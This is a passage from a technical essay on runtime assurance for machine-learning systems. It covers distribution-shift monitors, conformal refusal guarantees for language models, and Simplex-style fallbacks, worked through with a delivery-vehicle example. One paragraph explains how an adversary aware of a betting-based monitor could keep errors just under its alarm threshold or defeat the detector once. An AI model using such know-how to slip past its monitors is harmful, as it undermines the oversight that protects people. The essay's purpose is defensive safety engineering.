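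In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on images that had been blurred, overlaid with zigzags or geometrically distorted. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, only the geometric distortion, which the data set calls "translate", consistently triggered the alarm, although it was arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. In another experiment, three levels of fog were added to photographs, and only the thickest consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerance of five points. A person looking at the images could not have reliably predicted either result, which is a good reason to measure errors directly.

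When the data keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average error rate since deployment, so a long good record hides a recent decline. If the vehicle has missed 10% of 1,000 labelled obstacles when it starts the evening rounds, the average takes about 130 more labelled scenes to reach 15%, and the statistical margin adds to the delay. Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead, which suits a safety case better when a single bad week matters.

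### Making do with fewer labels

All of these outcome monitors need correct answers, though the answers may arrive late. Methods that work without them must assume something about how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy, and that assumption may also fail when conditions change.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the footage that people don't have time to label, then corrects for that model's mistakes. Suppose a large, slow model labels this footage, and its labels imply that the detector missed 40% of obstacles. On a smaller sample that people have also labelled, the miss rate is 42% by the large model's labels and 53% by the people's. The large model's figure is 11 points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all the footage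 is $40 + 11 = 51\%$.

The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the second model is. A good second model reduces the estimate's random variation, so the alarm can come sooner. Zhang and colleagues also adjust how much weight the second model's labels get. If that model misses the same cyclists as the detector, its labels carry little information and their weight should fall towards zero.

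In their experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In one experiment, they added increasing noise to photographs, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Monitoring with human labels alone raised an alarm at around step 800, and the new method did so at around step 760. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another experiment, a language model answered increasingly hard questions, and its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 530 with labels alone and step 500 with the new method. Stronger second models brought the alarm forward further, to about step 450 with GPT-4.1.

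These gains are modest. The delay fell by about a fifth for the photographs and an eighth for the language model. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% by default, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The correction works only if the labelled cases are a fair sample of the stream that the unlabelled ones come from. A second model would be worth having for the delivery vehicle, but it would not cut the delay from days to minutes.

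### Combining several assumption monitors

A guarantee usually depends on several assumptions at once, and not all of them matter all the time. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, discuss an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers had used a mathematical model to verify that it would neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The proof depended on assumptions such as these:

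1. The vehicle is in a state for which the verification succeeded.
2. It moves as the model of its dynamics predicts, within a known error.
3. When it detects an obstacle, the measured distance is accurate to within a known error.
4. So are the measured distance and angle to the pipeline.
5. The obstacle detector does not miss an obstacle.
6. It does not report an obstacle that isn't there.

The first, second and fourth assumptions always matter. When the detector reports an obstacle, the third and sixth matter too, but the fifth is irrelevant because there is nothing to miss. When it reports nothing, only the fifth matters in addition to the first, second and fourth. The paper's formula swaps the fifth and sixth, contrary to the explanation beside it. A monitor that required all six to hold at every moment would raise alarms when the guarantee still applied.

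Most of these assumptions can't be observed directly, so each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. The group's later paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), combines these probabilities into one confidence value for the guarantee. If the guarantee requires two independent assumptions to hold, and their monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The monitors must be calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor reports 0.8.

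Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on 194 simulated runs in which the underwater vehicle had to make a sharp turn near the pipeline. Some runs began outside the verified region, and in about a third, a fin could jam. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in the verified region, and the other checked whether it was moving as the model predicted. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so in this test a failed assumption did predict danger.

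Two monitors, used separately, gave a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one 80% and 66% of the time. Multiplying their outputs raised this to 82%, a small gain over the better monitor. A method that learned from joint data on both monitors and their assumptions reached 92%, but it requires engineers to collect that data.

The combined confidence value was sometimes too optimistic. In its worst range, it exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 18 percentage points. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed this overconfidence, but the value was then an average of 31 points away from the actual frequency. In the other test, a simulated car climbing a hill, the same tuning hardly helped. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the value as an early warning and not as the final judgement on safety, which seems right on this evidence.

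Independence matters most when a system has backups. Suppose that the delivery vehicle needs either its camera or a radar to work, and the monitors give each a 0.9 probability of working. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.99. If heavy rain disables both together, that chance may be only 0.9, so failure would be ten times as likely as calculated. When two assumptions must both hold, the possible overestimate is much smaller, because assuming independence gives 0.81 and the true probability cannot be below 0.8.

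### Linking a measurement to a claim

An alarm is of little use to an assessor who cannot tell which part of the safety case it affects. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, address this problem for driverless vehicles in factories. Engineers often take component failure rates from handbooks, but a component may fail more often in a particular factory. Jaradat and Punnekkat use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, to find the components that matter most. They then calculate how far each failure rate could rise before the system missed its safety target.

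The result goes into a safety contract, a short record that states the permitted range and refers to the relevant parts of the fault tree and the safety case. If the observed failure rate exceeds the maximum, the contract is broken and engineers know which parts to revisit. In one example, the probability that a vehicle loses the ability to detect obstacles must be at most $10^{-7}$ per hour, and the calculated value is $7.36 \times 10^{-8}$. The control system has an assumed failure rate of $4 \times 10^{-13}$ and a maximum of $3.41 \times 10^{-12}$, so it could fail about eight times as often as assumed without exceeding the hourly limit.

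Monitoring also stops being practical at that maximum. If the rates are per hour, a thousand vehicles running continuously would take over 30,000 years to produce one expected failure at the maximum rate. A single failure in the first few years would be strong evidence against the assumed rate, but years without a failure would add almost no support for it.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, applies the same idea to the whole safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and somebody has to correct the system or the safety case even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of hard stops per week, becomes a safety performance indicator only when the safety case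 contains a claim that a particular number would contradict.

How firmly a breach refutes a claim depends on the claim's wording. One claim in the delivery vehicle's safety case is that the vehicle stops in time whenever the detector reports an obstacle. A single collision with a reported obstacle refutes it. The claim that at most 5% of driving time falls after sunset is just as easy to check, because the company can count the hours.

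A claim about a probability can be true even when the rate in a sample is higher than claimed. If the true miss rate is 10%, two or more misses in ten labelled scenes will still occur about 26% of the time, so an indicator that treated "more than 10% in the sample" as a breach would often reject a true claim. The company could instead measure the gambler's wealth and set the threshold at 100. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 1%, so a breach would be good evidence that the claim is false.

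Indicators are most useful when they cover claims deep inside the argument as well as the top claim about injuries. An indicator for driving after sunset can lead the company to act before the first evening collision. The company has to decide separately, before any alarm, what the vehicle should do until the company responds.

### Rare failures, unreliable monitors and adversaries

Monitoring outcomes works badly for the failures that matter most. Suppose the safety case claims that at most one obstacle scene in a million ends in serious injury, and the true rate rises to ten in a million. Even with the best possible bet and every injury recorded, the alarm takes about 330,000 scenes to sound, during which three or four people are seriously injured. If the failures are rarer, the wait is longer but the number of injuries is nearly the same, because each injury provides only limited evidence.

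The company can instead monitor events that happen more often than injuries, such as near misses in which the vehicle stops within half a metre of a person. It then has to assume that near misses and injuries rise together. This may be false for the cases that cause concern, because a vehicle that never detects a child does not stop for the child, so no near miss is recorded.

Monitors depend on other assumptions, which can also fail. The labellers may overlook the same cyclists in the shadows as the detector, in which case the monitor never receives those misses. Engineers calibrate a confidence monitor on past data, so its probabilities can become wrong when conditions change, which is when the company needs them. A broken light meter can keep showing midday light levels after dark. The safety case should list these assumptions with the others, each with an owner and a sign of failure.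 Simple monitors are easier to check, so the company should use one, such as a clock, where it is adequate.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms even if an adversary chooses the scenes, as long as the expected loss stays within the target, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect an attack. Someone who knew that the company was betting with $k = 2$ could keep the miss rate at 17% and probably never trigger the alarm. Choosing the footage at random after the event makes it harder to avoid the labelled sample, and varying the size of the bet makes small, persistent attacks easier to detect. Neither helps against someone who needs to succeed only once, for example by covering a bollard with a pattern that the detector does not recognise. One missed bollard multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8 if it is in the sample, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

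## Guarantees that allow the system to refuse

A monitor raises its alarm only after the detector has missed some obstacles. Other methods let the system refuse, or abstain, and guarantee that its output is reliable whenever it does accept, even if the assumption of no distribution shift is false. In that case, the system may abstain more often, which leads to lost service instead of hidden errors.

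A method that can refuse needs to be both sound and complete. It is sound if it is unlikely to accept and then be wrong more often than promised. It is complete if it usually accepts when its modelling assumption holds.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve together. A delivery vehicle that never leaves the depot is sound, because it never fails to detect an obstacle, however the streets change. A vehicle that always drives is complete, because it never refuses when its assumptions about the streets hold.

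### Testing only what the learner needs

Many learning algorithms have guarantees that hold only if their inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) pairs such a learner with a tester that examines the data first. The tester should usually accept data that follow the assumed distribution and rarely accept data on which the learner falls short of its guarantee. This approach is now called testable learning.

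Checking the whole distribution is infeasible. Testing whether 100-bit strings are uniformly random, up to a fixed total variation distance, takes on the order of $2^{50}$ samples, or about $10^{15}$. No finite number of samples is enough to run the same test for a Gaussian.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test only the properties that the learner uses. Their main example is the halfspace, a rule that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a cut-off. The learner works because low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well on Gaussian data. The average of a polynomial depends only on the data's moments, which are averages of products such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$. For a standard Gaussian these three are 0, 1 and 0. The tester estimates all the moments up to some degree and accepts the data if they are close to the Gaussian values. Non-Gaussian data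 can pass, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that the approximation still holds for any data that do, and so does the learner's guarantee.

Adding a tester can make learning much slower. A function is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Known learners for monotone functions take roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps when the inputs are $n$ uniformly random bits, but any learner that comes with a tester needs time exponential in $n$.

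### Rejecting a whole population

Testable learning still assumes that deployment data come from the same source as the training data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) removes this assumption. Its learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment examples, then either rejects the deployment population as a whole or accepts it and returns a classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier it returns has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment. If the training and deployment input distributions are identical, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

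One of their tests is easy to follow in a simple case. Suppose that at 20 km/h the delivery vehicle can stop for any obstacle beyond a certain distance and for none closer, but nobody knows the exact distance. In trials it always stopped from 6.1 metres or more and never from 5.9 metres or less. Every cut-off that fits the trials lies between these two values, so all the candidate rules agree except within those 20 centimetres, which form the disagreement region. The engineers now record the distances at which obstacles appear on the town's streets. They do not need to record whether the vehicle could have stopped. If 1% of the obstacles appear in the disagreement region, any rule that fits the trials is wrong about at most 1% of them, however different the streets are from the test track. If 30% appear there, the learner rejects. (A real test also has to allow for sampling error.)

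This avoids the main weakness of the total variation bound. If every obstacle on the street appeared at 15 metres and every obstacle on the track at 3 or 8, the total variation distance would be 1, but the test would rightly accept.

The test cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers. If the correct cut-off on a wet road were 8 metres, obstacles would still appear at the same distances, so the test would accept, and the rule would be wrong about every obstacle between 6.1 and 8 metres. Klivans and colleagues measure this problem by $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule in the chosen family can achieve. They prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$. The guarantee therefore still holds when the assumptions about which inputs will occur are false, but not when the assumptions about the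 right answers are.

The other conditions are also strict. The efficient algorithms cover families such as halfspaces, small decision trees and short logical formulas, with training inputs that follow a Gaussian, uniform or similarly regular distribution. Even for halfspaces, the disagreement region is enough on its own only when the cut-off is zero. Otherwise, Klivans and colleagues have to combine it with a test of moments. Camera images follow none of these distributions and the delivery vehicle's detector is a neural network, so nobody can yet provide this kind of certificate for it.

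### Refusing single cases

Rejecting a whole town because of one badly lit lane is wasteful. In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues proposed PQ learning, named after the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a selector $s$, which accepts or refuses each case separately. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) states the two requirements: the selector must rarely refuse training inputs, and the probability that it accepts a deployment input and $h$ misclassifies it must be small.

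The second requirement limits the number of wrong answers the system accepts as a share of all cases, including those it refuses. If the limit is 5% and the selector accepts only a tenth of the cases in a new town, half of the accepted answers may be wrong. A safety case should therefore also state the error rate among accepted cases.

A selector, which refuses single cases, can also be used to test a whole population, because a learner can reject the population if the selector refuses too much of it. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They showed that an efficient method for rejecting whole populations yields an efficient method for refusing single cases, when neither method may assume anything about the training distribution.

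If the population-level learner accepts, the selector accepts everything. If it rejects, the rejection itself shows that the learner can tell a batch of $m$ deployment inputs from a batch of training inputs. Replacing the inputs in the batch one at a time must change its verdict somewhere along the way, which gives a weak test for single inputs, better than guessing by about $1/m$. The proof strengthens this test by repeatedly splitting the inputs into regions and running the learner again in each. Every region ends up as one of three kinds:

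- In some regions the learner accepts, and the system uses the classifier it returns there.
- In others nearly all the inputs come from deployment, and the system refuses them.
- In the rest nearly all the inputs come from training. Any answer will do there, because such cases hardly ever occur in use.

Without assumptions about the training distribution, PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning formulas that are an "or" of several "ands", a famous unsolved problem. Because the two models are equivalent, rejecting whole populations is equally hard. Like the clique theorem, this hardness result is conditional. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees any deployment data. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean staging scenes on a test track.

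By assuming that training inputs are uniformly random bits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues get a much faster algorithm for the same "or of ands" formulas. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a set of inputs that is far more common in deployment than in training and refuses that set. Each step removes few training inputs, so the selector still accepts most inputs like those in training.

### The least a system must refuse

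Completeness limits refusals only when nothing has changed. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks how much a system must refuse when its ordinary error rate is above the target. Let $\mu$ be the base risk, meaning the average loss if the system answers everything, and let $\alpha$ be the highest average loss allowed among the answers it gives. If it refuses a fraction $a$ of cases, the refused cases account for at most $a$ of the base risk, since no loss exceeds 1. The answered cases account for at most $(1-a)\alpha$. So $\mu \le a + (1-a)\alpha$, which rearranges to

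$$a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte's example is a language model with 72 billion parameters that finds names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its base risk is 0.24 and the target is 0.10, so it must refuse at least $0.14/0.90 = 15.6\%$ of inputs. To see why 14% is not enough, suppose each answer is either right or wrong and 240 of 1,000 are wrong. Refusing 140 wrong answers leaves 100 wrong among 860, or 11.6%. Refusing 156 leaves 84 wrong among 844, just under 10%.

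A system can reach that minimum only if every answer it refuses is completely wrong. Real systems use a confidence score to decide what to refuse. If the score is unrelated to which answers are wrong, the answers the system keeps will have the same error rate as the full set, so it can meet the target only by refusing everything. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Kotte had only two scores, both based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Across the models, these scores separated good outputs from bad ones on this task hardly better than chance (0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). No threshold could be certified at the 10% target, although the formula's minimum refusal rate is only 15.6%.

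The delivery vehicle has a miss rate of 53% on its evening rounds, and at that rate the formula requires it to refuse at least 47% of obstacle scenes. If it uses a clock to rule out night driving, it refuses 50%, so this very simple selector is close to the best possible here.

Kotte tested six open models on eight data sets covering name-finding, question answering, multiple-choice tests and the extraction of data fields. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most powerful of three statistical methods certified 80 combinations, and none exceeded its target on held-out data. But 72 of the 80 came from field extraction, where the models made few errors anyway. At targets of 5% and 10%, no method certified anything on the other three tasks.

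### When the data set changes

Kotte then calibrated systems on one data set and used them on another, such as from news articles to social media posts. The target risk was 10% in all 16 transfers, and the base risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%. Conformal risk control with a fixed threshold exceeded the target in 14 transfers. A version of adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting its threshold, also exceeded it in 14, at all seven step sizes that Kotte tried. Each method met the target in only two transfers, where it refused everything or nearly everything.

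The adaptive result needs some care because the update rule, as Kotte prints it, lowers the confidence required for the next answer after an error, so the system answers more after mistakes. In half of the transfers it answered about 90% of inputs or more. Kotte reports much better results on a milder shift over time (one violation in 25 settings, against 15 for the fixed threshold), but these are hard to reconcile with the printed rule.

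However, reversing the rule would not have met the target, because the reversed rule counts every refusal as a case without error. Under that rule, a system that answers a quarter of its inputs and gets 40% of those answers wrong has an error rate of 10%.

A third method, a monitor that releases answers only at thresholds its past evidence supports, never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers because it refused every input. In three other tests it released between 65% and 97% of outputs, but the base risk was already below the target, so answering everything would also have been acceptable. A more informative test had a base risk of 44% and a target of 40%. The monitor stayed within the target but refused 44% of inputs, when the formula requires refusing only about 6%.

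### Feedback on refused cases

This monitor has what Kotte calls full feedback, because it learns whether each output was right, including the outputs it refused to release. A system with feedback only on released outputs cannot detect whether a kind of case it now refuses has become safe. To learn this, it has to release some of those outputs, and under arbitrary shift they may all be wrong.

Kotte turns this into an impossibility proof. Suppose a system must keep the error rate among its released outputs below the target at all times, and an adversary chooses the cases. The system has to release or withhold each output before anyone knows whether it is right. The adversary can wait for the first release and make that output wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. Only a system that never releases anything can meet the guarantee.

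Full feedback doesn't defeat this adversary if the labels arrive after the decision, because the first release is still a risk. Kotte proves a weaker guarantee for the full-feedback monitor. For each threshold, the guarantee bounds the average risk of all cases so far that passed the threshold, whether or not the system released them. The monitor can therefore gather evidence on refused cases and begin releasing only when the average risk so far is low.

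As with adaptive conformal inference, a low error rate in the past does not prevent errors on the next cases. If a detector had missed 5% of 10,000 labelled daytime obstacles, and its confidence scores looked the same after dark, a single threshold with Kotte's settings would let it miss about 380 obstacles in a row on the first evening before the bound passed 10%.

### Refusing under adversarial conditions

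*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) develops a similar method for specialised language models, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant. An automatic verifier checks each answer against rules, for instance on dosage. For each candidate confidence threshold, the method runs a betting-based test of whether the error rate is below the target. It then releases the answers that meet the loosest passing threshold.

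The method released between 29% and 72% of answers on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions without a violation, at targets from 5% to 25%. Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in 16 adversarial settings, such as easy ones first and hard ones later.

| Method | Settings with a violation | Settings where it refused everything |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
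| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Learn then Test | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Answering everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In their abstract, Khosravi and Huo call the method non-refusing in every setting, but these results contradict that. The method is still the best of the five, since conformal risk control refused everything just as often and also had violations. But in more than half of the adversarial settings, it avoided violations only by refusing everything.

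The guarantee also allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. In one test on mathematics problems with a target of 40%, the running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases, and Khosravi and Huo still counted no violation. A hospital whose contract sets a 5% limit would want to know the size of that margin.

The proof assumes that the error rate never falls as the threshold loosens. It also assumes that the loosest safe threshold does not become stricter until the method restarts its tests, which a sudden change in patients could violate. The verifier also has to check refused answers, because if it checks only released ones, the method remains valid but can never move to a looser threshold.

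### Promising a minimum answer rate

One way to rule out empty guarantees is to require the system to answer a minimum fraction of cases. In *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a certificate must show both that the system will meet this minimum under the new conditions and that the error rate among its answers is low enough. If no threshold meets both requirements, the method issues no certificate. It uses labelled examples from the old conditions as evidence about errors, and unlabelled examples from the new conditions as evidence about the answer rate.

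The method requires ratios that measure how much more common each kind of case has become. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 when given the true ratios and only eight when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. On real data, it refused to certify when the questions shifted from Wikipedia to news. Liu and colleagues also prove that knowing only an upper limit on the ratios is not enough in general, however much data the engineers collect.

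A certificate like this would be more useful to the person approving the delivery vehicle than soundness alone, because it would show before launch whether the vehicle could do its job. The eight certificates suggest that such a certificate will rarely be available.

### Learning when to stop

So far each refusal has concerned a separate case, but a vehicle makes a long series of decisions, and each affects what it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to such sequences. The learner imitates an expert, such as a human driver. It has recordings of both the situations and the expert's actions from the training environment, but only the situations from the new environment, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands.

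The learner collects all the policies (rules for choosing actions) that fit the expert's recorded actions. It picks one to drive the vehicle and a few others as validators. The vehicle follows the driving policy as long as every validator would choose the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. On familiar roads the policies agree, so the vehicle rarely stops. On an icy road they may differ, which would show that the recordings do not determine what the expert would do there.

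A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument similar to the one behind conformal prediction. If 19 validators and one rival policy are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that the rival disagrees with the driving policy before any validator does is at most one in 20. A result from game theory extends this to every rival that fits the recordings, including the expert's own policy. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the journey.

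The guarantee compares the learner's costs with the expert's, up to the moment of stopping. It assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and is the same in both environments. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually if either assumption is slightly wrong. The method also needs recordings from the new environment before the vehicle drives there, so it would not help in a snowstorm if nobody had recorded those conditions.

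### Does refusing only move the danger?

When a monitor refuses to let a language model send an email, the email stays unsent. But if a vehicle refuses to continue when it is halfway across a junction, it is still in the junction, possibly with a lorry approaching. It cannot avoid acting, since braking, swerving and rolling on are all actions.

The objection is weak when the company rejects a whole town or timetable in advance, because the vehicle is still in the depot. It does apply to refusals made while the vehicle is moving, including those covered by Goel and colleagues' basic guarantee. Their example is a self-driving car that learned on dry roads and safely pulls over when it meets a blizzard. But pulling over in a blizzard is itself difficult driving, and the guarantee doesn't count anything that goes wrong after the decision to stop, so a car that drove onto a level crossing and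 stopped there could satisfy it.

The second version is a better answer because its guarantee covers the expected cost of the whole journey, including the part after the learner stops and the expert takes over. If the learner often handed over in situations that even the expert could not rescue, the total would be too high. However, the expert must be able to take over at once. A remote operator might need three seconds to understand the scene, and in that time a delivery vehicle moving at 20 km/h travels about 17 metres.

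The benefit of refusing in Kotte's example also depends on how well the fallback handles the refused cases. The system refuses 15.6% of cases and is wrong in 10% of the rest. If the fallback handles every refused case correctly, the overall failure rate falls from 24% to 8.4%. If it fails in every refused case, the rate stays at $0.844 \times 0.10 + 0.156 = 24\%$. The objection is therefore correct about refusal by itself, which prevents a failure only if the fallback handles the case better. A safety case that relies on refusals needs a separate claim about how often the fallback fails in the cases it receives, which will usually be the hard ones.

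## What the system should do after an assumption fails

After an alarm or a refusal, safety depends on the fallback, the behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer rely on its main guarantee. The fallback has its own assumptions, and some of them may fail together with those behind the main guarantee.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the system. A backup safety controller may do the job slowly or clumsily, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. When a monitor detects that the system is getting close to a dangerous state, a switch gives control to the safety controller. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight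 controller is highly optimised, and a second one uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The system has to switch to its safety controller before it reaches a dangerous state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test for when to switch. At every step, the monitor computes what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If any possible outcome is dangerous, the safety controller takes over immediately.

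Suppose the delivery vehicle's safety controller only brakes. In trials at 20 km/h, the vehicle always stopped in time for an obstacle 6.1 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 0.56 metres between checks, so the brakes must come on once an obstacle is within about 6.7 metres. On a wet road where stopping takes 8 metres, a vehicle following this rule brakes too late. The verification of the safety controller was correct, but it assumed a dry road.

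The monitor must also detect the obstacle. If it relies on the vehicle's own detector, an obstacle that the detector misses never triggers the switch. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a check on perception may need AI, because perception is difficult without it. They want the checker to be diverse from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. A short-range radar in the bumper would be a reasonable choice for the delivery vehicle.

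The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so its backup controller must be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their backup controller proposes a sequence of commands, which the system checks before relying on it. They proved that groups of simulated F-16 aircraft would not collide, even though the neural networks steering them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

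### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this design into a standard for drones, F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function, and adds an input manager that checks data before the other parts use it. Everything except the complex function has to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this is the level that the complex function's job would require.

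The standard sets an outer limit and a trigger threshold inside it. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, a recovery function takes over. It may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, where the complex function can resume, or it may only hold the aircraft between the threshold and the outer limit, which still counts as safe. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the protection has failed.

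Engineers also have to work out where the protection exists. For each recovery function $i$, they find the set $D_{RF_i}$ of operating points at which it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor $j$, they find the set $D_{M_j}$ of points at which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

and the aircraft may use the complex function only inside it. The formula requires a monitor and a recovery function at every point, but they could be for different faults. Nagarajan and colleagues word the condition more strictly, asking for a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery function.

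ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. It also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth, and advises against using a backup to excuse a badly designed complex function.

Engineers calculate the coverage during design, and ASTM excludes operation outside it from the standard's scope. If the wind is stronger than the engineers assumed, the recovery function may perform as badly as the complex function. F3269 therefore protects much better against an unreliable controller in a familiar environment than against an environment that the engineers misunderstood.

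### Stopping a road vehicle

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term minimal risk condition for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over driving. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the vehicle must reach this condition without help.

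The risk in a "minimal risk condition" is minimal only relative to the alternatives. A car is safer on the hard shoulder than in the fast lane, but stopping in the fast lane may still be better than driving on without working sensors. A safety case that promises only that the vehicle "will reach a minimal risk condition" leaves out where it will stop, how long it will take to get there and how long it can stay.

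### What a fallback claim must specify

Hodge and colleagues want a plan for monitor alerts to define the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to fix the problem. A claim about the fallback needs more detail. Suppose that a thunderstorm darkens the town at four in the afternoon. The timer that keeps the delivery vehicle off the streets at night does not react, but the detector can no longer be trusted. A usable entry for this case might look like this:

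| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Either of two light sensors stays below the lowest level in the daytime recordings for two seconds. |
| Time allowed | Five seconds from the first low reading until the vehicle is at walking pace. |
| Behaviour | Slow to 5 km/h, brake for anything the bumper radar reports, drive to the nearest mapped stopping bay and park with the lights on. |
| Assumptions it still needs | The radar works in heavy rain. The brakes work on wet roads. A free bay lies within 200 metres. |
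| How long it is safe | Three minutes of driving, then two hours parked, after which the battery can no longer power the lights. |
| Who may restore normal operation | The duty safety engineer, once the light has been above the limit for 15 minutes and the camera has passed a test. |

A reviewer can use the numbers to check the claim. The vehicle covers about 22 metres in the five seconds allowed while still relying on a detector that may be missing obstacles, and the safety case has to justify that risk. At 5 km/h it needs almost two and a half minutes to drive 200 metres, so three minutes is enough only if the nearest bay is free. The last field prevents a dispatcher whose parcels are late from making the decision.

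The assumptions behind the fallback deserve the most attention, because the fallback must be safe when the main assumption is false. Its evidence therefore has to come from those conditions. Suppose the main assumption fails in thunderstorms, and the fallback relies on a radar that works 99.9% of the time overall but only 90% of the time in thunderstorms. The safety case should use the 90% figure. Testing the fallback in dry weather would provide little evidence of how it performs in a storm.

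### Where the risk comes from

A short calculation shows how much each part contributes. Let $q$ be the chance that the main assumption is false, and $d$ the chance that the system detects this in time. Let $a$ be the risk of serious harm while the assumption is true, $f$ the risk in fallback, and $u$ the risk when the assumption is false and nobody has noticed. The total risk is

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,[\,d f + (1-d)\,u\,].$$

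If these figures describe one month of service, with $q = 0.01$, $d = 0.9$, $a = 0.00001$, $f = 0.001$ and $u = 0.1$, the total is about 119 in a million. Ordinary operation contributes 10 of the 119, the fallback contributes 9, and undetected failures contribute the other 100, although they occur in only one month in a thousand.

| Change | Risk per million months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | – |
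| Halve the risk in ordinary operation | 114 | 4% |
| Halve the risk in fallback | 114 | 4% |
| Raise timely detection from 90% to 95% | 69 | 42% |
| Halve the chance that the assumption is false | 64 | 46% |

Improving the guarantee would barely help. Even if the vehicle were perfectly safe whenever its assumption held, the total would fall only to 109 in a million. A company with these figures should spend its money on better monitors, or on controlling the condition so that the assumption fails less often.

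An alarm that arrives after the injury counts towards $1-d$, so $d$ depends on the detection delay as well as on whether the alarm is raised.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Fallback is a hundred times as risky as ordinary operation in this example, so switching to it needlessly in 1% of months would add about 10 in a million to the risk. Raising detection to 95% with a more sensitive monitor would not be worthwhile if it caused additional false alarms in more than about 5% of months.

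### A backup with the same fault: Ariane 5

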